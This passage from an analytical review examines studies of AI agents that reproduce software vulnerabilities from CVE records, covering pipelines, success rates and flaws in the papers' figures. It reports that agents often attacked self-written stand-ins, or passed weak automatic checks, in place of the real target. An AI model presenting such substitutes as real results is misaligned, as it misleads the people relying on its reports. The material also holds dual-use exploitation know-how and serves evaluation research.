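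The table implies 14 triggered flaws (18%), but the main results give 17 (21.3%) for the same framework and model. The totals for the other columns match the main results exactly, so one of the two trigger rates is probably a mistake. At either rate, most of the PoCs that ran did not work.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high rate for prototype pollution to libraries being simple to set up, and the low rates for cross-site scripting and SSRF to applications that need databases and several connected services. Setup can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the PoC task had working environments for all 80 flaws. Of their 12 PoCs for remote code execution, 8 ran but only one triggered the flaw.

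The agent triggered at most 17 flaws when given a working environment and the exact location of the flaw. Without either, it reproduced 18 end to end within three tries but only 8 in a single try, so the extra tries account for some of its success. But the expert inputs evidently helped with few of the flaws whose environments the agent could not build. Those applications were probably hard to attack as well as hard to install, for example because they required a login.

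### What a correct identifier adds

Yu and colleagues divided attacks on web applications into two stages. During reconnaissance, the agent probes the target and must name the CVE. During exploitation, it must achieve the expected effect, such as remote control of the server. If the agent fails to name the CVE, the researchers pause the run, add the correct identifier to the prompt and resume it.

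They prepared 70 vulnerable applications from two public collections, Vulhub and Vulfocus. They tested two agent frameworks on all 70 and five frameworks on a subset of 50, and scored each stage with its own measure:

- Targeted vulnerability recall is the share of all targets for which the agent names the right CVE by itself.
- Functional success rate is the share of targets entering the exploitation stage on which the attack works. Thanks to the injected identifiers, all the targets enter it.

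The researchers ran every test with and without a knowledge base containing example PoCs. The results below are for the 50 targets, all with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Framework | Recall, no knowledge base | Success, no knowledge base | Recall, with knowledge base | Success, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
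| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |
| All five | 54% | 57% | 87% | 75% |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% with accurate information about the vulnerability and recall of around 50%, and they conclude that reconnaissance is the limiting factor. But only the runs behind the 90% figure included example PoCs. Under matching conditions, the agents were about equally good at recognising and exploiting flaws without the knowledge base, and with it they recognised more flaws than they could exploit.

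The 90% also combines two kinds of help, the correct identifier and the example PoCs. The effect of the identifier alone can be estimated from a count of 51 runs in which an agent failed to name the CVE and then succeeded once it had the identifier. If all 51 come from the five frameworks' runs without the knowledge base, which seems to be the case, the 250 runs divide up like this:

| Help | Successful attacks | Rate |
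|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 36% |
| Correct identifier when the agent fails to name it | 142 | 57% |
| Identifier and example PoCs | 188 | 75% |

The CVE identifier added about 20 points, and the example PoCs added another 18. The first gain is large for an identifier, which contains no technical detail and helps only if the model remembers the CVE or can look it up with a tool. That gain would probably be much smaller for a flaw published last week. For undisclosed flaws, Yu and colleagues suggest injecting the vulnerable address, the parameter and the type of flaw instead, which would be a better test of what the agent can work out.

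The separate scores also help diagnose individual agents. On the full set of 70, with the knowledge base, CyberStrikeAI named slightly more flaws with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3 Pro (61 versus 59) but exploited fewer (45 versus 54). Yu and colleagues suspect that long error messages distracted GPT-5, because CyberStrikeAI keeps everything in one shared context.

### Correct answers in the middle of a full run

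Yang and colleagues inserted expert answers into complete runs to measure how much each correction changes the final result. They built 12 vulnerable systems, most of which require several attacks in sequence. Their pipeline used GPT-4o to list possible weaknesses, remove those that don't apply, choose the next one to attack, write the attack and correct its errors. The model received a profile of what is visible from outside the system, but no source code. They ran each version of the pipeline three times on each system.

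| Expert answers supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| List of weaknesses | 50% |
| Also which weaknesses apply | 53% |
| Also which weakness to attack next | 67% |

Even with all three sets of answers, a third of the runs failed, so writing a working attack was still a problem. The list of weaknesses added 19 points and the attack choices added 14, although Yang and colleagues describe the gain from the attack choices as the largest. They always supplied the answers in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attack choices would have added alone.

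The published rates also conflict with the counts of systems that each version solved in all three runs or in some of them. Those counts imply success rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72% for the three versions with expert answers, though the versions rank in the same order under both sets of figures.

Choosing the next attack was among the nine models' weakest stages when each stage was tested separately. Their priorities scored 0.25 on average for agreement with the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the weaknesses by CVSS severity score alone gave 0.245.

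The models tended to assess each weakness separately and overlook that one attack may depend on another. In one system, the experts recognized that they had to gain access before they could exploit a flaw to run code on the server, but GPT-4o ignored this dependency. When Yang and colleagues told the models the goal of each step, such as logging in as an administrator, average agreement doubled to 0.50. Advice to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31. An agent can therefore fail at a login because it doesn't plan for one, even when a weak password would let it in.

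The models sometimes misread correct information. About half of the errors in removing irrelevant weaknesses involved version ranges written with mathematical symbols. The models excluded ThinkPHP 5.0.20 from the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23, but included it when the same range was written in words.

### Starting from a finished PoC

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for finding and repairing memory errors in C and C++ programs. In the patch-only task, the agent receives a working PoC and the crash log and must repair the flaw. In the end-to-end task, it receives only the code and the build environment, so it must find a flaw, write a PoC and repair the flaw. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

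| Model | Patch-only repair | End to end: own PoC causes a crash | End to end: working repair of any flaw | End to end: repair of the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

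The first two rows are for an initial set of 615 flaws and the others for the expanded set of 920. Repair is much easier with a crash log, which names the file and line where the program failed. The gap between the two tasks was 63 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21 for GPT-5.4, almost entirely because GPT-5.4 was better at producing crashes.

Shi and colleagues conclude that finding vulnerabilities is the main bottleneck, but their design can't separate finding a flaw from writing a PoC for it, because the patch-only task gives the agent the results of both. An agent might have identified the right function and then failed to build a file that reaches it, as often happened in CyberGym.

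The cost limit also explains part of the gap. More than half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.5 hit the limit, and without it the model's end-to-end rate rose from 19.2% to 34.1%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6%.

For reproduction, the last column matters more than the one before it, because the goal is to confirm a particular CVE. GPT-5.4 produced a working repair in two thirds of the end-to-end runs, which is a fair result for someone who wants safer software, but it fixed the intended flaw in fewer than a quarter.

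### Expert inputs and the agent's own

Tests that score each stage separately give the agent inputs that experts have prepared and checked. An agent working alone rarely produces inputs this reliable. It may install software that starts normally but has a module switched off, or it may misidentify the flawed file. It then has to notice and correct the mistake during a later stage, which an isolated test never requires.

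Sinha and colleagues found that models are more likely to make errors when their context contains their own errors from earlier steps. Larger models had the same problem, although letting the models think before answering reduced it. An agent that starts a stage from an expert's result has none of its own earlier errors in its context, so its score for that stage may be too high.

Giving failed agents a clean start seems to help. Shi and colleagues restarted Claude Opus 4.5's failed runs with a fresh context, a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed. This raised the success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. They attribute the gain to the explanation rather than the second attempt, but they didn't test the explanation and the fresh context separately.

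Stage scores can also underestimate how well agents will do in a full run, because the flaws that agents carry through to a later stage without help are easier than average. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, the agents exploited about 68% of the flaws they had named themselves, but 44% of those for which they needed the identifier. GPT-5.4 produced a working repair in 97% of the runs where its own PoC had caused a crash, and in 87% of those where it started from the experts' PoCs.

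Correcting one stage may also change nothing if another is still broken. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a final statistical comparison that agents with Claude Opus 4.6 could do in isolation but never completed in a full run. Supplying perfect data for one earlier stage, tracking an animal's body, produced no successes. The comparison depended on results from every earlier stage, so a researcher who tested only that correction could wrongly conclude that tracking didn't matter.

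Finally, an expert's input can lack something the agent would have had if it had done the work itself, such as the administrator's password for its own copy of Bookrail.

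## Attempts to rebuild the vulnerable system from public records

A new CVE usually comes without a working copy of the vulnerable program, so an agent must first rebuild the system from public records. General agents did this for only 20% to 39% of the 80 web flaws in the study by Liu and colleagues. Several research groups have since built systems specifically for this task.

### What the agent has to recover

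To rebuild Bookrail, the invented library application, an agent has to recover:

- the exact version, because "before version 3.4.2" covers many releases and a package manager installs the newest one by default;
- dependencies that still install, although some libraries from that time may have vanished;
- a database with the right tables and at least one catalogue;
- the configuration, including the statistics module;
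- a librarian's account, and an administrator's account to create it with.

A single mistake can make a correct PoC fail. The table shows what could happen to the tester's finished Bookrail PoC.

| Mistake | Result | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed 3.4.2 | The server rejects the request | The request is badly written |
| The statistics module is off | An error page | The address is wrong |
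| The database has no catalogue | An empty export | The PoC asked for the wrong file |
| The account belongs to a reader | The server refuses access | The flaw needs an administrator |
| The server can't read the oracle's test file | The random string never appears | The flaw doesn't exist |

An agent that trusts its environment will respond to any of these results by rewriting a PoC that was already correct.

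*CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in real software. Some memory errors caused no visible crash because the program lacked a sanitizer. For flaws that overload a server, some oracles used a fixed limit, such as three seconds or 300 MB of memory, so the same PoC could pass on one machine and fail on another. In one run, an installation failed after the agent changed the system's search path for programs, but succeeded when the agent started again in a clean environment.

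Reproducing a flaw can require accounts and data even when exploiting it needs no login. CVE-2024-5129 lets anyone delete a dataset from Lunary, a web application, without logging in. To reproduce it, the agents had to install a database, write a configuration file, create the tables and start the server. Lunary's documentation gave wrong paths for the configuration files. The oracle could prove the deletion only if a dataset existed, so it first added an organisation, an account, a project and a dataset to the database. The run took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

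### How CVE-Genie works

CVE-Genie starts from a CVE identifier and divides the work among agents and ordinary scripts.

| Stage | Part | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Data Processor (script) | Downloads the vulnerable code and the public records |
| | Knowledge Builder | Condenses the records into a summary for the other agents |
| Building | Prerequisite Developer | Reads the code and documentation, lists the services and settings needed, and describes the finished state |
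| | Setup Developer | Installs and starts the program |
| | Setup Critic | Checks the log for a wrong version, a fake program or a server that never started |
| Attacking | Exploit Developer | Writes and runs the PoC |
| | Exploit Critic | Checks that the PoC triggers the right flaw without shortcuts |
| Checking | Verifier Developer | Writes an oracle for this CVE |
| | Flag Checker (script) | Runs the PoC with the oracle |
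| | Verifier Critic | Looks for weaknesses in the oracle |

The Data Processor reads the CVE entry and follows its links to the project's GitHub repository, where it downloads the latest affected version. It also collects the description, the type of flaw, any patches, and linked pages whose addresses contain words such as "advisory" or "bounty". These pages often include a PoC. The system doesn't search the web beyond the links in the entry.

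Every run takes place in a fresh virtual machine with the same version of Linux. The agents have only a command line, so they can't use a browser or read a PoC that exists only as a picture or video. They can spend at most 45 minutes and $5 on each CVE.

### Results for 841 CVEs

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of its two models, o3 and o4-mini. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) within three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44.

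The researchers say they included every CVE with publicly available source code, but 841 CVEs seems low for a whole year. They note that the US vulnerability database tracked more than 40,000 flaws in 2025. Tran and colleagues found a GitHub patch for about 7% of the full catalogue, and the same share of 40,000 would be 2,800. The selection was therefore probably narrower than the stated rule implies.

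An extended version of the paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), breaks the results down by type of software. These are the largest groups and the desktop applications:

| Type of software | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 163 of 224 | 73% |
| AI platforms | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| Command-line tools | 18 of 37 | 49% |
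| Web applications | 171 of 383 | 45% |
| Desktop applications | 6 of 34 | 18% |

Libraries are easier to install and call, as in Liu and colleagues' study, while a web application's installation guide may be on another site.

A public PoC seems to help. For the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-Genie reproduced 178 of 319 flaws with a PoC (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%). The two versions of the paper differ on what share of all successes had no PoC. The extended version gives 54% and the later one 46%, so one of them has probably swapped the groups. The counts for the 25 types fit the lower figure better.

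Ullah and colleagues found that the effect of having a PoC varied by vulnerability type. CVE-Genie reproduced 46% of cross-site scripting cases with or without one. For one category of authentication flaw, it reproduced all 4 cases with a PoC but only 4 of 11 without. Success on command injection fell to 0% without a PoC, but that group had only two cases.

The researchers checked 50 reported successes by hand and found all of them correct. They also checked 50 reported failures and found that 12 were correct PoCs that the system had rejected, often because the agents had recorded too little proof. If that share holds for all 413 failures, the true success rate is about 63%, though with a sample of 50 it could plausibly be between 58% and 69%.

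### Withholding parts of the public record

Ullah and colleagues tested which records matter most by removing some of the information about 15 CVEs that CVE-Genie had reproduced consistently. CVE-Genie had three attempts at each.

| Information supplied | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| No security advisory or PoC | 11 of 15 |
| No patch | 10 of 15 |
| CVE description only | 9 of 15 |

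Without the patch, the agents often searched unrelated parts of the code until their budget ran out. Without the advisory, most failures came from setup and verification, because advisories often list the required library versions and describe how to recognise success. An advisory can therefore help an agent set up the environment even when the agent could write the PoC without it.

Ullah and colleagues conclude that PoC code gives the strongest guidance, but removing the patch led to one more failure than removing the advisories and PoCs. A difference of one flaw in 15 is too small to show which matters more. The 15 flaws were also easy, and reproducing harder flaws might depend more on the missing records.

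In one case, the agents recovered the missing PoC from another public record. CVE-2024-4340 is a flaw in the Python library sqlparse that makes the program crash on deeply nested input. With all the records, the reproduction took 5 minutes and cost $0.27. Without the advisory, the agents found a test that the developers added with the patch, and inferred the PoC from it in 9 minutes for $0.67. With only the description, they needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50.

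### Removing parts of the system

Ullah and colleagues used the same 15 CVEs to test what each part of CVE-Genie contributes.

| Change | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| No Prerequisite Developer | 13 of 15 |
| No Knowledge Builder | 9 of 15 |
| No critic for the oracle | 8 of 15 |
| No feedback | 5 of 15 |
| One agent with all the tools | 0 of 15 |

Without the critic, the share of false reproductions rose by 47 percentage points (7 of the 15). Apparently, every flaw that the system no longer reproduced still passed the automatic check, so the score from that check alone would have been perfect.

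The full system had already reproduced all the flaws, as in He and colleagues' test of prepared logins. This probably exaggerates every drop, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger ones.

Ullah and colleagues' single agent reproduced no CVEs, and they conclude that standalone models can't yet reproduce them from start to finish. This conclusion is too broad, since OpenHands, also a single general agent, reproduced some of the web flaws in Liu and colleagues' study end to end. Ullah and colleagues' single agent also had no feedback and at most 100 tool calls per attempt, while each agent in their full system had up to 60 of its own.

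### What feedback and retries could not fix

Feedback from the critics mostly fixed small problems. One round was usually enough if, for example, the Setup Developer hadn't checked that a server was running, but when it had built a simplified imitation of the program, the imitation often remained after five rounds. The final system therefore allows one round for the setup, one for the PoC, and up to five for the oracle.

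Rerunning the process helped when installation failed by chance. In a trial on 60 CVEs, the number of successes rose over repeated runs and levelled off at the seventh. Most of the variation came from the setup, and results were more stable once the program was running.

None of the CVEs in Discourse, a forum program, got past the build stage, because its README file only links to instructions elsewhere. A person could have followed the link, but the agents had no way to open it, and neither feedback nor retries could supply the missing instructions. The agents used their budgets exploring the code instead. Ullah and colleagues describe the virtual machine as offline, but the agents could install packages in it, so the restriction presumably applied to ordinary web pages.

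Seven flaws could not work on the Linux machine because four needed Windows file handling, two needed macOS features, and one needed Microsoft's web server. Other builds depended on container images that were no longer available.

Of the 413 failures, 198 ran out of money or time in all three runs. About 80% of these were cost overruns, and more of those overruns occurred while writing the PoC (59%) than while building the program (41%).

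### Building C and C++ programs for SEC-bench

In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used agents to build a benchmark of memory errors in C and C++ programs. They started with 38,201 entries from the OSV database, kept the 4,836 with enough documentation, and narrowed those to the 898 that had an available sanitizer report. Before any agent started, scripts prepared a container with dependencies and settings for each project.

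A manager agent then assigned work to three other agents and sent inadequate results back with comments. A builder compiled the program, an exploiter found or wrote a PoC, and a fixer prepared a patch. Each worked only on the flaws that had passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Success rate at this stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | | 898 |
| Builder | 81.7% | About 734 |
| Exploiter | 39.4% | About 289 |
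| Fixer | 69.2% | 200 |

Reproduction doesn't require the last stage, so the relevant rate is about 32% (289 of 898), not the 22% that reached the final benchmark.

Feedback worked well for compilation because a compiler usually reports what went wrong, such as a missing library, and the builder can try again. It was less useful when a bug report didn't explain how to trigger the flaw. The exploiter succeeded on only 17% of the flaws in UPX, a program that compresses executable files. Lee and colleagues attribute this to bug reports that lacked detailed steps and to the specialised knowledge the flaws require.

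Choosing the exact version also needed human help. The researchers checked the finished entries and found 17 where the patch or the PoC didn't work as expected on the chosen version. For these, they started from the official patch and went back through the project's history until they found a version that the PoC crashed and the patch fixed.

Even with a working environment, general agents failed on most of the 200 finished tasks. The best one wrote a working PoC for 18% of them, given the code, a description and a sanitizer report. The exploiter had worked from the original bug reports, some of which contained a PoC. Access to those reports probably accounts for much of the difference, but the comparison also favors the exploiter because the 200 tasks include only flaws on which it succeeded.

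### Linux kernel flaws from a patch

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software instead of agents for most of the reconstruction. Its system, K-REPRO, works on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and building an old version of the kernel is fairly standard. K-REPRO takes only a patch as input. A fixed script builds the kernel as it was one change before the patch and starts it in a virtual machine with a sanitizer switched on. The agent can then read the code, write and run PoCs, and inspect the kernel with a debugger, but it is not allowed to search the internet.

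The test set came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on Linux. Pu and colleagues kept 100 of 116 cases, leaving out those whose patch was not in the main Linux repository or whose kernel would not start.

| Model and number of runs | Reproduced | Average cost per case | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning, one run | 47 of 100 | $4.66 | 34 minutes |
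| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, very high reasoning, one run | 56 of 100 | $4.02 | 19 minutes |
| Repeated runs | 64 of 100 | | |

If the 16 excluded cases counted as failures, the single-run rate for GPT-5.1 Codex Max would fall to 48% and the repeated-run rate to 55%. The original rates measure how well the agent writes PoCs once the environment exists, while the lower rates are closer to what a person starting from any KernelCTF case could expect.

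A patch without a CVE description was enough for about half of the cases. However, Linux developers often explain a bug in the message accompanying a patch, so the agent may still have had a description of the bug. It also had a console inside the virtual machine, which avoids the login problems of web applications.

The agent can use kernel messages and the debugger to check whether its PoC reached the flawed code and what happened there. If the virtual machine stops responding, the agent can restart it from a saved state. This feedback can help the agent find the right order of system calls or the right values. It can't provide a patch missing from the main repository or make an old kernel start, and the agent never received those cases.

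The automatic check accepts any kernel crash, even one caused by a different flaw. Pu and colleagues therefore inspected the stronger model's successes by hand to confirm that the crashes occurred at the right place. For the other runs, they relied on automatic rules to reject invalid successes.

### Revising the plan or repairing the code

When a PoC fails, an agent has to decide whether to correct the script or try a different attack. The dual-loop framework by Liu and colleagues, called CVE2PoC, makes this decision explicitly. A planner reads the CVE description and the code, and decides how to attack. An executor writes the PoC and puts it through increasingly strict checks, from correct syntax to a comparison with the patched version. A third component then examines any failure and chooses between two loops:

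- If the script contains a mistake, such as a parameter in the wrong format, the executor repairs it and keeps the plan.
- If the plan can't work, such as SQL injection through a page that never uses the database, the planner makes a new one.

CVE2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. The second group comes from PatchEval, so experts had already reproduced each flaw by hand.

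The first loop can recover facts that an error message reveals, such as the correct way to call a function. The second can recover facts in the code that the planner misread or overlooked, such as which page leads to the flaw.

Neither loop is designed to handle a mistake in the environment. If Bookrail's statistics module were off, the PoC would get an error page, and the framework would have to treat this as a fault in either the script or the plan. Repairing the script would not help, and a new plan would help only if the planner happened to notice the missing module in the code and included a step to turn it on. This matters less for JavaScript packages, which usually have few settings.

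### Why these rates are higher than a general agent's

Most of these rates are well above the 22.5% that the best general agent reached on 80 web flaws, but the studies differ in almost every respect.

| System | Flaws tested | Main starting material | How the system or researchers confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | 841 in many kinds of software | CVE entry, code, patch and advisories if available | Its own oracles and critics; manual check of a sample |
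| SEC-bench's builder | 898 memory errors in C and C++ | Bug report and prepared container | Sanitizer; manual check of the final set |
| K-REPRO | 100 in the Linux kernel | Patch and running kernel | Kernel crash; manual check of the stronger model's successes |
| CVE2PoC | 617, mostly in JavaScript packages | CVE description and code | Layered checks, including the patched version |

The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference in success rates. CVE-Genie's rate was 28 percentage points higher for libraries than for web applications, with the same agents and budget. KernelCTF includes only flaws that someone has already exploited, and SEC-bench's candidates all have a sanitizer report. The general agents had little more than the code and a CVE description, while CVE-Genie could also read patches and published PoCs.

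Retries also raise the rates for both general agents and K-REPRO, so a rate from repeated runs can't be compared with one from a single run.

Automatic checking can understate or overstate a success rate. CVE-Genie's strict critics made its rate too low, whereas CVE-Factory's checks accepted many results that human reviewers later rejected. *FORGE*, another system of agents, reports success on 67.8% of 603 CVEs from CVE-Genie's dataset, but it relies mainly on a language model's judgment and counts any result rated above "no evidence" of exploitation as a success. Its rate and CVE-Genie's 51% therefore measure different things, even though the CVEs overlap.

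Lee and colleagues' test of a single agent better shows how much dividing the work helps, because both designs used the same 50 flaws and the same framework. The team completed all three stages for 13 flaws, and the single agent for 7. The team built more programs (45, compared with 36), but once a program was running, the team and the single agent triggered the flaw at nearly the same rate (36% and 33%, respectively).

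## What agents do when information is missing

An agent that lacks a fact, a password or a working copy of the target can look for the missing item, guess, keep trying without it, give up or ask someone. It can also build a replacement for the target and attack that instead. A success rate doesn't show which of these the agent chose, so researchers have begun to read the logs of agents' runs, often called trajectories.

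### A test that starts from a CVE identifier

In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) told agents only the CVE identifier of each flaw. The 30 flaws are in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. Ten are command injections, ten are authentication bypasses, and ten are buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold.

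Firmware is especially hard to run outside its device. Manufacturers usually distribute it as one packed file built for a different processor from an ordinary computer's, and its programs expect hardware that the tester doesn't have. The agent has to find the right file, unpack it, identify the vulnerable program and run it in an imitation of the device. This last step is called rehosting.

All the agents used the OpenCode framework, with instructions to write a plan, carry it out and summarise the result. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5. Each model ran three times on each CVE, for a total of 450 runs.

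He, Wu and colleagues divided the work into six phases, which they didn't reveal to the agents.

| Phase | Points | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | 15 | Vendor, affected version, vulnerable function |
| Get the firmware | 15 | The correct firmware file |
| Unpack it | 15 | The device's file system |
| Find the vulnerable program | 15 | The program and the cause of the flaw |
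| Run it | 20 | Logs from the running service |
| Trigger the flaw | 20 | A PoC and a log of its effect |

A language model assigned the points and had to cite a file or a log line for every score above zero. In the last two phases, the agent earned no points for work on a stand-in, such as a mock server or a program into which it had copied the vulnerable code. The phases made up 80% of the overall score, and the agent's written plan the other 20%.

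### Five flaws reproduced out of 30

Eight of the 150 CVE–model pairs (5.3%) had a real reproduction within three runs. GLM-5.2 accounted for five, and MiMo-V2.5 was the only model with none. The eight pairs cover five CVEs and include 16 successful runs.

In 12 of those 16 runs, the target was one of two devices that were unusually easy to start. One had the same type of processor as the test machine, so it needed no emulation. The other runs MikroTik's operating system, which the company also supplies in a version for virtual machines. GLM-5.2 reproduced the remaining three flaws by running the real programs under emulation. These cases contradict the paper's conclusion that success is possible only on devices with the same type of processor as the test machine.

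The average overall score, taking each model's best run on each CVE, was 51.1 out of 100. The agents earned many of these points by planning and gathering information, so the score doesn't mean they typically got halfway to a reproduction. Average scores were 13.9 out of 15 for gathering information, but 3.7 out of 20 for running the vulnerable program and 2.8 out of 20 for triggering the flaw. One GLM-5.2 run scored 59.2 without trying to start the program.

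### Attacks on a stand-in

The most common failure was simulation substitution, the use of a stand-in written by the agent.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation substitution | 204 | 45.3% |
| Found the program but could not run it properly | 93 | 20.7% |
| Did not get the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| Could not unpack the firmware, or analysed files from elsewhere | 36 | 8.0% |
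| Infrastructure failure | 15 | 3.3% |
| Real reproduction | 16 | 3.6% |
| Not accounted for | 11 | 2.4% |

The last two rows are calculated, since the published failure categories cover only 423 of the 450 runs.

In the Bookrail case, an agent that couldn't install the application might write a small web server with an export page that doesn't check file names. The agent's PoC would then read a file outside the export folder, and an oracle that checks for the random string would find it. But the agent put the flaw there itself, so the result would not be evidence about Bookrail. The stand-ins in ReproBench could likewise produce real crashes and convincing reports.

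He, Wu and colleagues call this failure previously unreported, but CVE-Factory's reviewers also found it, and one of CVE-Genie's critics looks for fake programs. ReproBench adds a count of such failures among general agents that had no critic to stop them.

The true number of stand-ins is probably higher than 204, because each run has only one main failure label. For example, in a run on a flaw in NETGEAR routers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its initial plan that the "actual NETGEAR router hardware and vulnerable firmware are not available". It then wrote a simulated server without ever trying to download the firmware. The scorer recorded this as a failure to get the firmware, with substitution as a secondary label.

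The number of infrastructure failures is also doubtful. The paper's appendix says 81 runs left no log because of problems such as provider errors and timeouts, but the main results list only 15 infrastructure failures. At least 66 of the 81 must therefore be counted under other outcomes in the table. If none of the 81 was a substitution, the substitution rate among the runs with logs would be 55%.

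An agent can use a stand-in without deceiving anyone if it discloses the substitution. For example, an agent might accurately report, "I could not get the firmware, so I tested a replica," and the replica might help a developer understand the flaw. He, Wu and colleagues write that agents substitute instead of reporting failure, but they don't count how many final reports disclosed the substitution. The 45.3% therefore measures how often agents tested the wrong thing, and the rate of false claims could be much lower.

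The type of flaw seems to affect how likely agents are to use a stand-in. Half of the command injection runs scored nothing after the first phase, which the researchers attribute to how easily a short script can imitate such a flaw. Agents got the firmware in 73% of the buffer overflow runs, perhaps because those flaws depend on the real program's exact memory layout. This explanation is plausible, but the firmware for some of the command injection flaws was also harder to download.

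### One download attempt in 15 runs

CVE-2020-14140 is an authentication flaw in several Xiaomi devices. In one of the 15 runs on it, the agent checked Xiaomi's download server for the firmware, found it, unpacked it and read the relevant code. In the other 14, the agents assumed they couldn't get the firmware and wrote mock servers in Python without making any download requests.

Testing the assumption would have taken a few seconds. Even a failed request would have been useful, because the agent could then have tried a regional website or an archive. But the run that checked didn't reproduce the flaw either, because it read the code without running it. So 14 runs gave up a real chance to reproduce the flaw, but it's unclear how many would have succeeded.

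He, Wu and colleagues also looked for phases in which a few runs on a CVE did well while most scored very low. They found 19 such splits, of which 12 were in getting the firmware, five in running the program and two in finding it.

Some differences between runs came from a lack of knowledge rather than an untested assumption. On a D-Link flaw, CVE-2024-6045, only 4 of 15 runs used the tool needed to unpack the encrypted firmware. An instruction to attempt a download before declaring the firmware unavailable might have helped with the Xiaomi flaw, but it wouldn't have helped an agent that didn't know the right unpacking tool.

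Agents that assume software is unavailable are sometimes correct, as in nearly half of CVE-Factory's substitution cases. ReproBench included only CVEs with obtainable firmware, although two of them had dead or region-locked download links. An agent that always assumed firmware was unavailable would be right more often on an ordinary sample of old devices than on ReproBench.

### Do stronger models substitute less?

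He, Wu and colleagues write that stronger models do not necessarily substitute less. They attribute substitution to the difficulty of the task and the models' default behaviour rather than to weak models. Substitution occurred with all five models, so using a well-regarded model is not enough to prevent it.

The evidence for the broader claim is thin because the paper doesn't report substitution rates by model. It also doesn't define "stronger". If strength means performance on this benchmark, GLM-5.2 was the strongest model, and the researchers say it resisted substitution better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which would suggest the opposite conclusion.

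Missing logs make the comparison even harder. GPT-5.5 has no log for 35 of its 90 runs, compared with 3 for MiMo-V2.5. The GPT-5.5 runs with logs lasted only four minutes on average, while GLM-5.2 runs lasted 25. Taking the best of three runs reduces the effect of lost runs on the scores, but not on substitution rates, which include every run.

The study's design also limits the claim. All five models used the same agent framework and prompt, and either could encourage or discourage stand-ins. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that its failure labels sometimes didn't fit their defined categories. They support its reliability with three worked examples but don't report how often it agreed with human reviewers.

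The choice of CVEs could have raised or lowered the substitution rate. All 30 have plenty of public evidence, which makes a real reproduction easier but also gives an agent enough detail to write a convincing imitation. A fairer test of model strength would compare older and newer models from the same family, in several frameworks, and publish the rate for each.

### Repeating an attempt that can't work

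Some agents keep working on the real target but never question a mistaken assumption about their own work. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of Qwen models that can run on a single graphics card. The agents received the source code and a description for each of ten CyberGym flaws, and succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the agent identified the vulnerable function and the right cause.

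When trying to reproduce a flaw in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, many agents wrote files that began with the marker of the wrong image format. The program rejected these files before it reached the flawed code. The test server's response didn't explain the rejection, so agents couldn't tell from it whether a file was in the wrong format or was correctly formatted but missed the flaw.

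| Format marker in the agent's files | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the first file | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong at first, corrected later | 7 | 3 |
| Never correct | 13 | 0 |

These counts are reliable because García-Carrasco and colleagues took them from the submitted files, without having to interpret the agents' behaviour. In one run, the agent submitted 243 different files, all with the wrong marker, and from the 18th onwards it repeated its written reasoning word for word. In another, the agent made the same mistake 27 times, then inspected its own file, corrected the marker and succeeded on the next attempt.

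The model alone didn't determine which of these happened. The configuration that submitted 243 files in one run solved the same flaw in another.

Across all ten flaws, 48.5% of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first file. The second file succeeded in 14.8% of the runs that got that far, and each later file had about a 3% chance. Part of this decline occurs because the runs still going after two attempts are mostly on hard flaws. But more attempts also add little when they all rest on an assumption the agent never checks.

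### Trying to log in without credentials

A failed run can look like a lack of skill when the agent never found a fact it needed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial security task to distinguish these two causes of failure. The agent had to find a generated value, complete a series of steps and then use the value. Automatic checkpoints recorded whether the value ever appeared in the output the agent saw.

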